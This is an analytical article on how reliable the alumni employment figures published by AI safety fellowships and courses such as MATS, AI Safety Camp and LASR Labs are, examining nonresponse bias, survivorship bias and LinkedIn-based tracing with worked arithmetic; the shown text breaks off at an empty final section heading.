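# The credibility of alumni outcome reports from AI safety training programs

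## The training programs and the results they report

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Since 2018, a number of organisations have set up programs to bring newcomers into the field. Some programs last eight days, and one can last more than a year with its extension. Many of these organisations publish figures for what their alumni go on to do, often as high as 70, 80 or 90 percent. An outcome report is any public document in which a program states what its alumni did afterwards, from a long survey write-up to one line in a recruitment post.

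### Two main cases and five smaller ones

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a full-time research fellowship. Fellows work for 10 to 12 weeks under an established researcher, called a mentor, usually in Berkeley or London, and can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research. *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, the MATS home page, reports 631 participants since late 2021. Cohorts grew from 63 fellows and 20 mentors in winter 2024 to 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025, according to MATS's *Winter 2024* and *Summer 2025* pages. In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year.

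MATS fellows pay nothing. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing, plus housing, meals and travel. The mentors volunteer, but each fellow still costs at least $27,000, excluding offices and staff. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS has raised its offer to $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical work.

An online analysis of MATS selection data, which deserves some caution because it is unsigned, reports about 2,200 applicants and about 120 offers for the summer 2026 round, or one offer for every eighteen applicants. Language models did the early screening and scoring, about 600 people went on to apply to particular mentors, and the mentors' ranked lists decided the offers. People selected this way probably had decent prospects before the program began, which makes it harder to tell from any outcome figure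 how much the program helped them.

MATS is an American public charity that relies on grants and donations. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has funded it heavily.

AI Safety Camp has run since 2018. Participants join volunteer teams, now online, and work on a project for about three months alongside their degree or day job. A research lead proposes each project, refines it with the organisers' help and then interviews possible teammates. The first eight editions had 74 teams and 251 participants in total; the ninth alone had about 150 people. In 2024 the camp counted 222 applications for places on teams, so an applicant had a far better chance of getting in than at MATS, and mostly had to convince one research lead.

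The camp has little money. Its organisers ran the ninth edition as volunteers after freezing their own salaries. While raising funds for a tenth, they estimated that a minimal version without stipends for participants would cost $58,000 and a normal one $313,000. The minimal budget would cover the stipends and computing of two MATS fellows.

Five other programs come up repeatedly in discussions of alumni outcomes:

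- BlueDot Impact teaches courses on AI safety, largely to people new to the subject, and has raised $35 million.
- ARENA runs machine-learning engineering bootcamps in London for about 30 people at a time.
- LASR Labs puts people into teams of three or four for 13 full-time weeks in London to write a technical paper, on a stipend that Nawab (2026), in *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*, gives as £11,000.
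- The Talos Fellowship prepares people for careers in European AI policy.
- ML4Good runs free eight-day residential bootcamps, with one track for technical work and another for governance and strategy.

The programs require very different commitments. Someone who moves to London for 13 weeks to write a paper is much more likely to be planning a job change than someone who takes an introductory course.

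### Who reads the figures

Applicants have to decide whether to give up three months, and perhaps a job, and which program to try first. Much of their information comes from lists of projects and mentors. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, a post from December 2026, Garg describes months of applying in AI safety, mostly without success so far, as reading "mentor pages, project after project". Garg then compared the public project lists of four programs, including MATS and AI Safety Camp. A project list doesn't show whether the work leads to employment, so applicants turn to the employment percentage in the recruitment post.

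Private donors sometimes decide whether a program survives. AI Safety Camp's organisers told donors that their gifts would determine whether the tenth edition ran or the camp went on indefinite hold.

Grantmakers choose among programs, and between training and other uses of the money. They can also ask for data that the public never sees, so a published figure may matter less to them than to anyone else. Their reasons for supporting a program can be quite informal. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, has donated to MATS and has backed it as a recommender advising the Survival and Flourishing Fund on grants. In the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he attributes his support to the program's reputation, the good work he has seen come out of it and the favourable comments he heard while advising the fund. He also discloses that MATS sponsors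 the podcast. In his introduction, he speaks of "some 446 alumni working at nearly every AI safety organization". At that time, 446 was MATS's count of all its fellows to date, and MATS put the share working in the field at about 80 percent. The slip is small and possibly just loose phrasing, but it counts everyone who attended the program as working in AI safety.

### One invented cohort

A hypothetical program admits 100 people, and 90 of them finish. A year later, it surveys all 100. Sixty reply, all of them finishers, and 48 of the 60 work in AI safety.

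The program can now truthfully print any of these:

- 80 percent, which is 48 of the 60 who answered
- 53 percent, which is 48 of the 90 who finished
- 48 percent, which is 48 of the 100 it admitted

A program's headline rate is the one it publishes, and the denominator is the group it divides by. Suppose a program has 100 alumni, 60 answer its survey, and 48 of those work in the field. Dividing by 60 gives 80 percent, which in effect assumes that the 40 who didn't answer resemble those who did. Dividing by 100 gives 48 percent, which assumes that none of the 40 work in the field and is surely too harsh. If all 40 do, the share is 88 percent. The true share is somewhere between 48 and 88 percent, and nobody can narrow that range without finding out more about the 40.

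None of these percentages measures what the program changed. That depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to both the person and the job without the program. Suppose that 36 of the 48 would have found such work anyway. Then the program made the difference for 12 people. If employers would have filled nine of those 12 posts with somebody equally good, the field gains only three workers, though the reported rate is still 80 percent.

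### Five kinds of document

How much a reader can check depends a good deal on where the figure appears.

Survey reports contain the most information. The program writes to its former participants, tabulates their answers and publishes the results at length, as MATS did with its 2024 alumni survey. MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025. According to the unsigned analysis of MATS data, 123 people responded. The analysis tabulates outcomes for the 106 from the fourth cohort onwards and includes warnings about who tends to reply. In 2026 MATS said it was preparing an updated impact analysis, but none appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the 2024 report remains its latest full account.

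A cohort retrospective covers one intake, usually within months of its end. About five months after its spring 2024 extension phase, which had 36 scholars, MATS found that 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety and another 22 percent were doing some safety-related work. If all 36 answered, those figures represent 22 and 8 people. A third were pursuing independent research, and readers will disagree about whether that is a career in the field or a way of looking for one. Readers of a retrospective know which people it covers and how long they have had, but five months is short, and a cohort's figures can rise or fall a lot afterwards.

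To compile a traced job list, someone looks alumni up on LinkedIn or employers' pages and records where they work. AI Safety Camp's organisers keep such a list, which they present as the positions they happen to know about. Outsiders can also trace alumni. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay checked more than 600 profiles by hand from nine fellowships, including MATS and Talos, and found around 80 percent of alumni still working in AI safety. Clay calls the result preliminary. Tracing includes people who ignore surveys, but it depends on what they choose to put on a public profile and cannot show why anyone took a job.

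Recruitment posts and donation appeals are much shorter, and they are written to attract applicants or money. A recruitment post generally gives the outcome figure in one sentence, near the stipend and the names of the mentors. A program's home page also uses the figure to attract applicants, while a donation appeal presents it as a track record that justifies the request. These purposes don't make the figure false, and it may be based on careful data, but a reader who has only that sentence cannot tell whether it is a guess.

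### The headline rates in December 2026

For years the figure given for MATS was 80 percent, which is now out of date. A copy of the MATS home page from after June 2026, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, gives 80 percent and more than 527 researchers trained. The newer copy gives 75 percent and 631 researchers. For Talos and BlueDot, the table uses the wording that an outside auditor of 17 programs took from the two programs' publications in 2026.

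| Program | Headline rate | Kind of document | Denominator | Stated method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 75% now working in AI alignment, transparency and security | Home page, current copy | "Alumni", no number | None |
| MATS | About 80% now working directly in AI safety or security | Recruitment post for summer 2026 | "Alumni", no number; 446 fellows to that date | None |
| LASR Labs | 90% have gone on to work in AI safety or security | Recruitment posts, the latest for winter 2027 | "Alumni from previous cohorts", no number | None |
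| Talos | 70% | Donation appeal | 83 alumni, of whom 58 count as successes | None beyond the fraction |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | One-line public claim | "Graduates", no number | None; no definition of "impactful" |

If both MATS percentages cover everyone who had ever taken part, about 422 people were working in the field at the earlier date and about 473 at the later one, a gain of roughly 50 against 104 new participants. The percentage may have fallen because the newest fellows were still in the program or had only just begun to look for work, in which case the drop means very little. Or some older alumni may have left the field, or MATS may have changed whom it counts. An applicant would draw very different conclusions from each explanation, and readers could mostly tell them apart if MATS gave the number of people behind each percentage and the date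 of the count.

Talos is the only program in the table that gives the numbers behind its percentage. Its 70 percent is 58 of 83 people, so readers know that 25 fall outside the count and can ask about them. LASR reports 90 percent without those numbers. Its cohorts have 12 to 16 people, so one person's career moves a cohort's rate by six to eight points, and a figure as round as 90 could easily have been 85 or 95 by chance.

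This table is not a sound basis for ranking the programs, because they count different outcomes. MATS counts people who are working in the field now, while LASR counts people who "have gone on to work" in it, which can include somebody who took a safety job for a year and then left. BlueDot counts only jobs started within six months, and the others set no time limit. BlueDot's 25 percent is low compared with the fellowships' figures, but its course is open to people who are merely curious. A quarter of its graduates starting new and relevant jobs within six months would be a striking result, but readers would need to know which jobs qualified and how many graduates the program asked to judge it.

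### From attendance to lower risk

All these programs ultimately aim to reduce the risk of disaster from AI. After attending, a person is meant to get a job in the field and do useful research or policy work that reduces this risk.

Nearly every figure above concerns the first step, from attendance to a job. The programs report that alumni attended and later had jobs, which does not establish that they had the jobs because they attended. This is the counterfactual question again, and it cannot be answered with a headline rate, even one with a good denominator.

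There is only a little evidence on the second step, from job to useful research. MATS reports that it has helped to produce more than 220 publications, with over 19,000 citations and an h-index of 59 (59 of the papers have at least 59 citations each). These figures are evidence that fellows do research and that other researchers notice it. However, citations measure attention, and research in this field can attract attention without being useful. For example, specialists still disagree over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used and heavily cited method for training language models on people's judgements, has been good or bad for safety on balance.

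MATS supports research based on many different accounts of how to reduce risk, rather than trying to settle such disputes. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, its co-executive director Ryan Kidd compared the program to an index fund. This seems a sensible strategy under uncertainty, but it leaves MATS without a single standard for judging whether an alumnus's research was useful, since two of its mentors might give opposite answers.

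The outcome reports do not measure the last step, whether useful research lowers risk. To measure it, a program would need to know how likely a catastrophe was before and after the research, and no one can observe either probability.

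## Response rates and the alumni who did not answer

Programs usually survey their alumni to find out where they work, and many alumni don't answer. The response rate is the share of people asked who fill in the survey. Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when those who answer differ from those who don't.

The true rate for all alumni combines the two groups:

true rate = r × (rate among responders) + (1 − r) × (rate among the rest)

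An alumni survey measures the response rate and the share of responders who work in AI safety, but not the share of nonresponders who do. If the two shares differ, a headline rate based only on responders is wrong by the difference multiplied by the fraction of alumni who did not answer. For example, if half the alumni answer and responders are 20 percentage points more likely than nonresponders to work in AI safety, the headline rate is 10 points too high.

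### The 2024 MATS survey

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two of them, or 46 percent, answered. The most recent cohort had finished less than a year earlier, and the oldest about two years earlier.

The survey was long, although the headline rate required only the question that had alumni choose a category for their current work. MATS also asked about job applications since the program, publications, and how much MATS had contributed to either. It asked which parts of the program had been valuable, whom alumni had met there, whether MATS had harmed any of their outcomes, and what help they would like now. It also asked them for a career plan and a theory of how it would do good, and requested that they spend no more than five minutes on this answer.

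Of the 72, 49 percent said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29 percent said they were doing alignment research independently. MATS adds these to get 78 percent, which is 56 people.

Some other percentages in the report are based on fewer respondents, or on an unclear number of them. MATS says that 54 percent of respondents, or about 39 people, got past the first round of interviews for a job. It then says that 64 percent of those "who shared more details" accepted an offer, but doesn't say how many people shared them. If all 39 did, 25 people accepted jobs. Elsewhere MATS gives 16 respondents as 20 percent, although 16 of 72 is 22 percent. These are small problems, and MATS deserves credit for stating the response rate in its second sentence.

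### How far 46 percent can go

If the 72 people who answered are 46 percent of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 didn't answer. If none of those 85 worked in the field, the true rate was 56 out of 157, or 36 percent. If all of them did, it was 141 out of 157, or 90 percent. The table shows some cases in between.

| Share of the 85 silent alumni working in the field | Rate for all 157 alumni |
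|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 25% | 49% |
| 45% | 60% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 78% (same as responders) | 78% |
| 100% | 90% |

MATS selects people who want to work in AI safety, so some of the alumni who did not answer surely went into the field, but it would be strange if all of them did. A true rate of 60 percent is plausible because it requires only about 45 percent of them to be in the field, which would make them a little more than half as likely to be there as the alumni who answered.

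The range from 36 to 90 percent is 54 points wide because 54 percent of alumni didn't answer. A bigger program with 1,570 alumni and 720 answers would have a range just as wide.

If MATS had picked 72 alumni at random and all of them had answered, the margin of error would be about seven points either way. But alumni decided for themselves whether to take part, and a conventional margin of error doesn't account for any error this introduces. Reporting the result as "78 percent, plus or minus seven" would therefore make it look much more certain than it is.

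The 61 percent that MATS reported for full-time safety work after its spring 2024 extension is based on even fewer people. Only 18 of the 36 scholars took part in the follow-up, and 11 of them were working full-time in safety. The true share for all 36 is between 31 and 81 percent, depending on what the other 18 were doing. Three of the 18 who took part had no job. MATS reports this as 17 percent of scholars in its summary, though it notes the small sample further down.

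An earlier survey of the same scholars, at the end of the extension, gives some idea of who doesn't respond. Sixteen people answered, mostly from the London office, where 45 percent of the cohort worked. Another 45 percent worked remotely, mainly for visa or personal reasons, and visas were also among the scholars' main worries about finding a job. The people MATS heard from least in that survey may well have had the hardest job searches ahead of them.

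### Late answers

Researchers sometimes use late respondents as a rough guide to people who never answer, on the theory that both groups are less keen to reply. MATS did not publish a comparison of late and early respondents, but a correction to the 2024 report contains a small part of one.

One of the 72 respondents reported working on AI capabilities, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. Two more alumni of the same four programs gave that answer, but they first completed the survey in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics. Adding them would raise the share from 1.4 percent to 4.1 percent, or three out of 74. MATS argues that this would be misleading because several other alumni also answered late and are not counted in the 74.

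MATS is right about the arithmetic, but only one of the 72 people who replied in time gave such an answer, compared with at least two of the much smaller number who replied late. With numbers this low, the difference could easily be chance. It is still the only public evidence on how prompt and late responders to this survey differed, and it suggests that the late answers were less flattering. MATS could provide better evidence by publishing all the late answers together.

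### The 2025 survey

*MATS fellow selection* (2026), the unsigned analysis of MATS data, is the only public source on MATS's survey from the third quarter of 2025, so that document's reliability matters.

The document is dated 10 May 2026 and is not on MATS's own website, and MATS does not appear to have confirmed it publicly. But the author seems to have had access to internal records, since the document draws on five cohorts of applications and on mentors' ratings of fellows, lists the mentors who dropped out of the summer 2026 round, and recommends changes for the autumn round. An outsider would have struggled to invent all this and had little reason to. Notes about a bug "saved to project memory" suggest that an AI coding agent did at least some of the work.

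The document is probably genuine, but it is careless. The author writes that alumni most often named professional connections and a stronger résumé when asked how MATS had helped them. But in the accompanying table, research and technical skill comes first with 32 mentions, followed by the résumé with 30 and connections with 24. Networking and credentials do rank ahead of it if one adds several rows. The author also claims that application data explain at most about 25 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings, then lists a cohort for which the figure is 34 percent.

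More seriously, the table of employers puts 94 percent of the 18 respondents from the extension of the summer 2025 cohort at an AI safety organisation and 100 percent at a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Both figures can describe current employers only if nearly everyone is counted under both headings. The author's summary puts 50 to 80 percent or more at AI safety organisations, but every cohort in the table is at 83 percent or higher. The employment figures are not safe to quote without seeing the underlying answers.

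MATS received 123 survey responses, the largest share of them from the summer 2024 to summer 2025 cohorts. Of the 106 people in the table, 33 came from the summer 2025 cohort or its extension. That cohort was still in session or had barely finished when the survey went out, so nearly a third of the people in the table had little or no post-program outcome to report.

The author gives no response rate. If MATS sent the survey to roughly the 446 fellows it counted in its summer 2026 recruitment post, about 28 percent responded, well below the 46 percent of 2024. This estimate is very rough, since some of the 446 may have joined after the survey. At a 28 percent response rate, the range of possible true rates for any outcome is 72 points wide.

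Skipped questions are a separate problem, because the author counts them as a "no". A fellow who had received a grant but left that question blank counts as unfunded. This lowers the reported rates, while a shortage of unsuccessful respondents raises them, and there is no way to tell how much the two errors cancel out.

The document describes the respondents as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni and recommends treating the results as an upper bound. The results are an upper bound only if the alumni who didn't answer did worse, and the document doesn't compare them with those who did answer. The recommendation may still be good practical advice.

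### Silence and failure

Alumni who have left AI safety are probably less likely to respond than those who have done well in it. They have less interest in helping a program in the field, may no longer read the email address on file, and may not enjoy explaining what happened. A founder with a success to report is more likely to enjoy filling in the form.

But successful alumni are also busy. A researcher with a conference deadline may ignore a long questionnaire that asks for a theory of change, and one who is settled in a job has little to gain from answering. Alumni who are still looking for work might value the contact. In the 2024 survey, 39 percent of respondents said job recommendations would help them, and 46 percent wanted introductions to collaborators. A poor outcome or experience also doesn't stop everyone from replying. One respondent was a postdoctoral researcher on topics outside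 alignment, and another called the MATS experience slightly negative. The three unemployed scholars answered the extension follow-up.

*Predicting Whether MAIA Worked* (Klinger, 2026) discusses the same uncertainty for a conversational tool that many users get through government agencies. Klinger worries that the tool's impact surveys could be biased in either direction. Perhaps only successful heavy users respond, which would make the results look too good, but other reasons for responding could make them look too bad.

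Some evidence suggests that the MATS alumni who did not answer were not very different from those who did. After the 2024 report came out, MATS told a commenter that the survey data were incomplete and that it was separately researching where each alumnus worked. In a later post inviting applications for its ninth program, MATS said that 80 percent of its pre-2025 graduates were working on AI safety or security. If that figure comes from the separate research and covers nearly everyone, nonresponse had little effect on the survey's 78 percent. But the 80 percent figure could instead come from later surveys, and it includes cohorts that the 2024 survey left out.

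*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found a similar result, which is also some evidence, since 218 of its 647 profiles came from MATS. However, it covers only people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field may not list it.

It seems reasonable to assume that the 2024 alumni who did not answer were at least half as likely to be in the field as those who did, and at most equally likely. That puts the true rate between about 57 and 78 percent. This assumption is a judgement, and a reader who thinks the non-responders were even less likely to be in the field could defend a lower figure.

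### Asking alumni and looking them up

Few programs publish results from both a survey and a search of public records. One exception is a two-week summer school in quantum information that the University of Waterloo in Canada has run for undergraduates since 2009. It resembles the AI safety programs in some ways. It is free and accepts about 11 percent of applicants, and its organizers hope that the students will stay in a young technical field.

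Donohue, Laforest and colleagues (2026), in *USEQIP*, looked for alumni on professional websites and social media in January 2026. Early that year, they also sent a survey to everyone who had attended since 2018.

| | Survey | Online search |
|---|---|---|
| Alumni covered | 198, from 2018 to 2025 | 387, from 2009 to 2025 |
| Alumni reached | 36 (18%) | About 320 (over 82%) |
| Share of graduates reached who were still in the quantum field | 55% (18 of 33) | 66% |
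| Range if the missing alumni could all be in or all be out | About 10% to 92% | About 55% to 72% |

The ranges in the last row are approximate because some of the missing alumni were still undergraduates, and because Donohue and colleagues report finding 320 people in one sentence and 312 in the next. Even so, the search shows that more than half of graduates probably stayed in the field, while the survey is consistent with almost any share having stayed.

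The survey also gave a lower rate than the online search, the opposite of what one would expect if only successful alumni answered. This doesn't prove that unsuccessful alumni were more likely to reply. The survey covered more recent years, and with 33 graduates a few different answers would have changed the rate a lot. Respondents also classified their own work, and another nine chose "quantum-adjacent", whereas in the online search the researchers decided what belonged in that category. People who stay in a research field also tend to leave more traces online, which could raise the rate found by the search.

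Twenty-five of the 36 survey respondents felt that the school had influenced their path a great deal, and a search of LinkedIn pages could not have shown this. A program has to ask alumni for this kind of opinion, though the answers have weaknesses as evidence of what the program caused.

Response rates also depend on when a program asks. When the school asked students for feedback during the course, between 52 and 74 percent responded, depending on the year, compared with 18 percent for the alumni survey. A program can get a good response rate by surveying everyone on the last day, but hardly anyone has a career outcome to report by then.

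### Reducing the uncertainty

The simplest remedy is to get more answers. Reminders and shorter forms help. A program could send its full questionnaire first, then ask those who did not answer only where they work now. ML4Good asks applicants to commit to completing surveys after the bootcamp, although it has no formal way to enforce this.

Programs can use public information to look up alumni who did not answer. For its 2022 alignment course, BlueDot Impact surveyed all participants and checked their online presence, including LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts. It found that 37 percent of all 342 participants were working on AI safety. This method counts people with no online evidence of AI safety work as outside the field, so if anything the figure is probably too low, provided that BlueDot judged the evidence correctly. Evaluators commissioned by AI Safety Camp had only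 24 survey answers and also researched participants' careers independently.

If looking everyone up takes too long, a program can pick some of the silent alumni at random and try hard to reach them. Suppose MATS had drawn 20 names from its 85, telephoned until it reached all of them, and found that 12 worked in AI safety. The estimate would be 60 percent for the silent group and 68 percent for all alumni, the latter with a margin of error of about ten points either way. Reaching those 20 people would have replaced a range of 54 points with one of about 20. The names have to be drawn at random, because calling the 20 people whom the staff know best would bring back the original problem.

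A program can also adjust the rate using what it already knows about its alumni. For example, it might have 100 alumni, of whom 40 took an extension and 60 did not. In the extension group, 32 answer the survey and 28 of them work in the field. In the other group, 18 answer and nine work in the field. The raw rate is 37 out of 50, or 74 percent, but extension fellows make up 64 percent of respondents and only 40 percent of alumni. Weighting each group by its share of all alumni lowers the rate to 65 percent.

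This adjustment assumes that within each group the people who answered resemble the people who didn't. MATS has plenty of information for this, including applications and mentors' ratings. But if the figures in *MATS fellow selection* are right, application data predict mentors' ratings only weakly, and presumably they would be no better at predicting a job two years later. Klinger's similar remedy is to predict the tool's impact from users' conversations, which exist even for users who don't answer a survey.

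Even a program that does none of this can publish the bounds in one sentence, such as "78 percent of the 72 who answered, and between 36 and 90 percent of all alumni." That would look worse in a recruitment post than the 78 percent alone, which is presumably why programs don't write it.

ML4Good's evaluation is more thorough than most. In 2026 it published an impact assessment that it had prepared for a funding application. The assessment includes the survey's response rate and an attempt to extrapolate the results to alumni who didn't respond. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before sending the survey, so it couldn't pick the most flattering ones afterwards. It also calculated a full cost per outcome.

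Any extrapolation depends on the success rate it assumes for the alumni who did not answer. In the 2024 MATS figures, counting only the known successes gives 56 people in the field. If the silent alumni match the responders, the rate stays at 78 percent, but the count rises to about 122 and the cost per person placed falls by more than half on the same data. If they are half as likely to be in the field, the count is about 89 and the rate is 57 percent. A funder comparing cost per outcome across programs therefore needs to know which assumption each program made.

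## Survivorship bias in job lists, profiles and testimonials

Survivorship bias arises when a count includes only the people who stayed, succeeded or remained visible. A perfect response rate does not remove it. In the invented cohort used earlier, a program admits 100 people and 90 finish. Suppose the program surveys only the finishers and all 90 answer. If 72 work in AI safety, the program can report 80 percent with no nonresponse. If just one of the ten dropouts works in the field, the rate for everyone admitted is 73 percent.

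A reader who knows a survey's response rate can at least calculate a range of possible outcomes that accounts for people who didn't respond. Readers can't do this for people who were never on the mailing list unless the program publishes how many there are.

### People who did not finish

MATS limited its 2024 report to people who completed the full program before winter 2023–24. The report originally listed five alumni working on AI capabilities, but MATS removed two because they didn't meet this criterion. The correction may be proper, since both could have finished with a later cohort. But the same criterion excludes anyone who dropped out, and the report does not give the number of dropouts.

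Leaving out dropouts probably has little effect on MATS's headline rate, because few people quit a paid fellowship with free housing. If the first four programs had ten dropouts in addition to their roughly 157 alumni, and none of the ten worked in AI safety, counting them would lower a true rate of 78 percent to 73 percent.

The extension phase is a stricter filter. MATS had 63 scholars in its winter 2023–24 program, and 36 people took part in the extension. The 61 percent that MATS reported for full-time safety work covers only the extension group. It excludes scholars who left after the main program, including any who had already decided that the field was not for them.

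Dropouts matter more for an online course, which people can easily abandon. BlueDot Impact reported that 37 percent of the people offered a place on its 2022 alignment course, or 123 people, worked in AI safety, compared with 18 when they were accepted. The 37 percent avoids the problem because it includes people who dropped out. If 200 people had finished, including 110 of the 123, BlueDot could have advertised that 55 percent of its graduates worked in AI safety. However, it barely tracked attendance that year, so it could not easily have separated the finishers from the rest.

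### Job lists without a denominator

In *Funding Case* (December 2024), Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch asked donors to fund an eleventh AI Safety Camp. They wrote that alumni had founded 10 organisations and taken 43 jobs, and they listed the positions by employer. The list has 29 entries labelled as jobs. Adding seven internships, four scholarships and a contract brings the total to 41, and adding the founders, of whom there are at least 16, brings it to at least 57.

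The list contains 57 positions, and one person may have held several of them. The first nine camps had about 400 participants, so at most about 14 percent of them held a listed position. That isn't a success rate, because the organisers say that many more alumni work on AI safety as PhD students or independent researchers. The list therefore leaves out some successes and all of the failures, and a reader cannot tell which omission is larger.

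A list of successes is much more useful when it also gives the number of participants checked. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, looked up 101 participants from three of the camps and found 21 whose first publications on AI came after the camp. The total lets readers see that the search did not find this outcome for the other 80.

Recruitment posts often include a shorter list of alumni successes. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* names four employers of its alumni, including Google DeepMind, and two organisations that alumni founded. The fellowship was then recruiting its seventh cohort. Six successful alumni from the first six cohorts would be enough to make the list accurate.

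Donors do reason from such lists. Ellen's fundraising page for the camp, *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, repeats the list of positions, and donors explain their gifts underneath. Jay Bailey, who gave $1,000, wrote that many people in alignment seemed to have entered through the camp, and said this view rested largely on "vibes". Bailey was considering only people already in the field, but a donor needs to know where everyone who attended ended up. If 40 researchers in the field attended a camp, its total attendance could have been 50 or 5,000.

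AI Safety Camp has not changed its approach much since. In its appeal for a twelfth edition, it again points donors to lists of outputs and gives no rate.

### Testimonials

MATS has quoted the heads of two research organisations as evidence of its impact. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception, said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, thought that his research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year.

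The Apollo statement went through several rounds of selection before appearing in the 2024 survey report. Of about 157 alumni, 72 answered the survey. The form included a question about any other impactful outcomes, with a note that most people would probably leave it blank. Sixteen people answered it, and MATS printed a selection of their answers.

A testimonial is good evidence that something happened once, but poor evidence of how often it happens. A program with 157 alumni has about eight people to quote if 5 percent would praise it warmly, and nearly 80 if half would. In either case it could publish a page of six glowing quotations, and readers could not tell from the page which case was true.

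ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, presents 12 fellows' accounts from 2022 to 2025 on its *Alumni outcomes* page. Chris Clay found 84 current or former ERA fellows on LinkedIn, so the page leaves out at least 72 people. In a 2023 post about what some former fellows were doing, ERA told readers that it did not intend the post as proof of impact.

MATS also deserves some credit for printing several complaints from alumni. One respondent thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. Another expected to go into technical research because of MATS but was less than 70 percent sure that this was good. Readers still can't tell how common such views were.

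The same success can also appear in more than one program's record. AI Safety Camp's list includes two founders of Apollo and four of its employees. Both programs may have been necessary, so neither is wrong to mention Apollo, but a funder who adds up the two records will count it twice. This overlap is probably common, since Clay found nine people who had gone directly between MATS and AI Safety Camp.

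### Leaving the field later

Most outcome reports describe alumni at a single point in time. Alumni who have already left the field count against the program if it reaches them, but such a report doesn't show how quickly people are leaving.

This matters especially when a program is growing, because most of its alumni are recent. Suppose a program doubles in size every year, 90 percent of each cohort are in the field after one year, and that share falls by ten percentage points each year after.

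| Finished | People | Still in the field | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years ago | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 3 years ago | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 2 years ago | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| 1 year ago | 160 | 144 | 90% |
| All alumni | 300 | 248 | 83% |

The program can report 83 percent even though it has lost 40 percent of its oldest cohort. With four cohorts of equal size, the same pattern of departures would give 75 percent. MATS has grown a lot, and its 78 percent combines four cohorts. Publishing the rate for each cohort would help, although with 72 answers in total, each rate would be based on only a few.

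Some people show signs of leaving the field before they go. One respondent to the 2024 survey had been applying for AI safety jobs for years, found short-term grants too stressful and had begun to doubt that continuing would do much good. Someone in that position could easily be counted as working in the field in one survey and have left by the next.

Survivorship bias is worse in a job list that only grows. Holton and Yagudin quoted the camp's list as it stood in January 2024. By December the organisers had added ten positions and removed none. Seven entries on the list are for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that had closed that April. The list accurately records where alumni once worked, but a donor can't use it to learn how many are still in the field.

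### Clay's 647 profiles

Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the largest public attempt to trace alumni across programs. Clay chose nine "late-stage" fellowships, meaning those that could lead directly to a job, and found 647 people who listed one of them on LinkedIn.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
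| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |
| All | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

The rows add up to 665, presumably because some people are counted in more than one. In total, 139 people (21.5 percent) had done at least one other fellowship. Clay thinks the real share may be higher, since people are less likely to list a less competitive program.

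Clay found it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another fellowship. Others see nothing wrong with a career change that takes six months of funding instead of three. Repeat fellows are hard to count in a retention figure, though, because someone in a second fellowship is doing AI safety work but may still have no job in the field.

Clay's estimate that about 80 percent were still working in AI safety is the weakest part of the work. It came from a quick summer project in which AI tools extracted the data and Clay judged each case. Clay said there had been no formal definition of AI safety work, and agreed that it would be surprising if every fellowship retained people as well as MATS does. The dataset also includes current participants, and if the 80 percent counts them, it partly reflects people who have not yet had the chance to leave. The separate estimate that about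 30 people had non-safety roles at frontier labs came from the same quick project.

The larger problem is that the profiles leave out many alumni. Clay estimates that they cover between a third and a half of the total. The true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent if they cover half, or from 27 to 93 percent if they cover a third.

People who left the field are probably overrepresented among the missing alumni. People write LinkedIn profiles partly for their next employer, and MATS may be the most valuable entry for someone applying to AI safety organisations. A bank or a games company may never have heard of it, and the applicant may prefer not to explain three months of work on extinction risk. One commenter compared the 218 MATS profiles with the 446 alumni that MATS claimed and suspected that many of the others had left the field. The commenter also suggested that some senior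 researchers might have removed MATS to avoid unsolicited messages, which would bias the figure the other way, but thought this less likely.

The size of the bias depends on how much less often alumni who left the field list their fellowship. Among the profiles, people in the field outnumber people outside it by about four to one. If those who left are half as likely to list the fellowship as those who stayed, about 67 percent of all alumni are in the field. If they are a quarter as likely, the share is about 50 percent. No one has measured this difference, but a program could do so by checking its list of alumni against LinkedIn.

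Clay's post appeared on 2 January 2026, but an audit of 17 programs, published later that year, dates it to January 2024. That cannot be right, because MATS had only about 220 current and former scholars by early 2024, so 218 profiles would have covered nearly all of them rather than a third to a half. The date matters because Clay asked other people to investigate how many fellows would have entered the field anyway, and the auditor complains that nobody has done so. They had had less than a year to do it, rather than the more than two years that the audit's date implies.

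The dataset could also show what share of alumni remain after one, two and three years. Clay lists this as an open question and offers to share the data with people with a good use for it.

### A few very large successes

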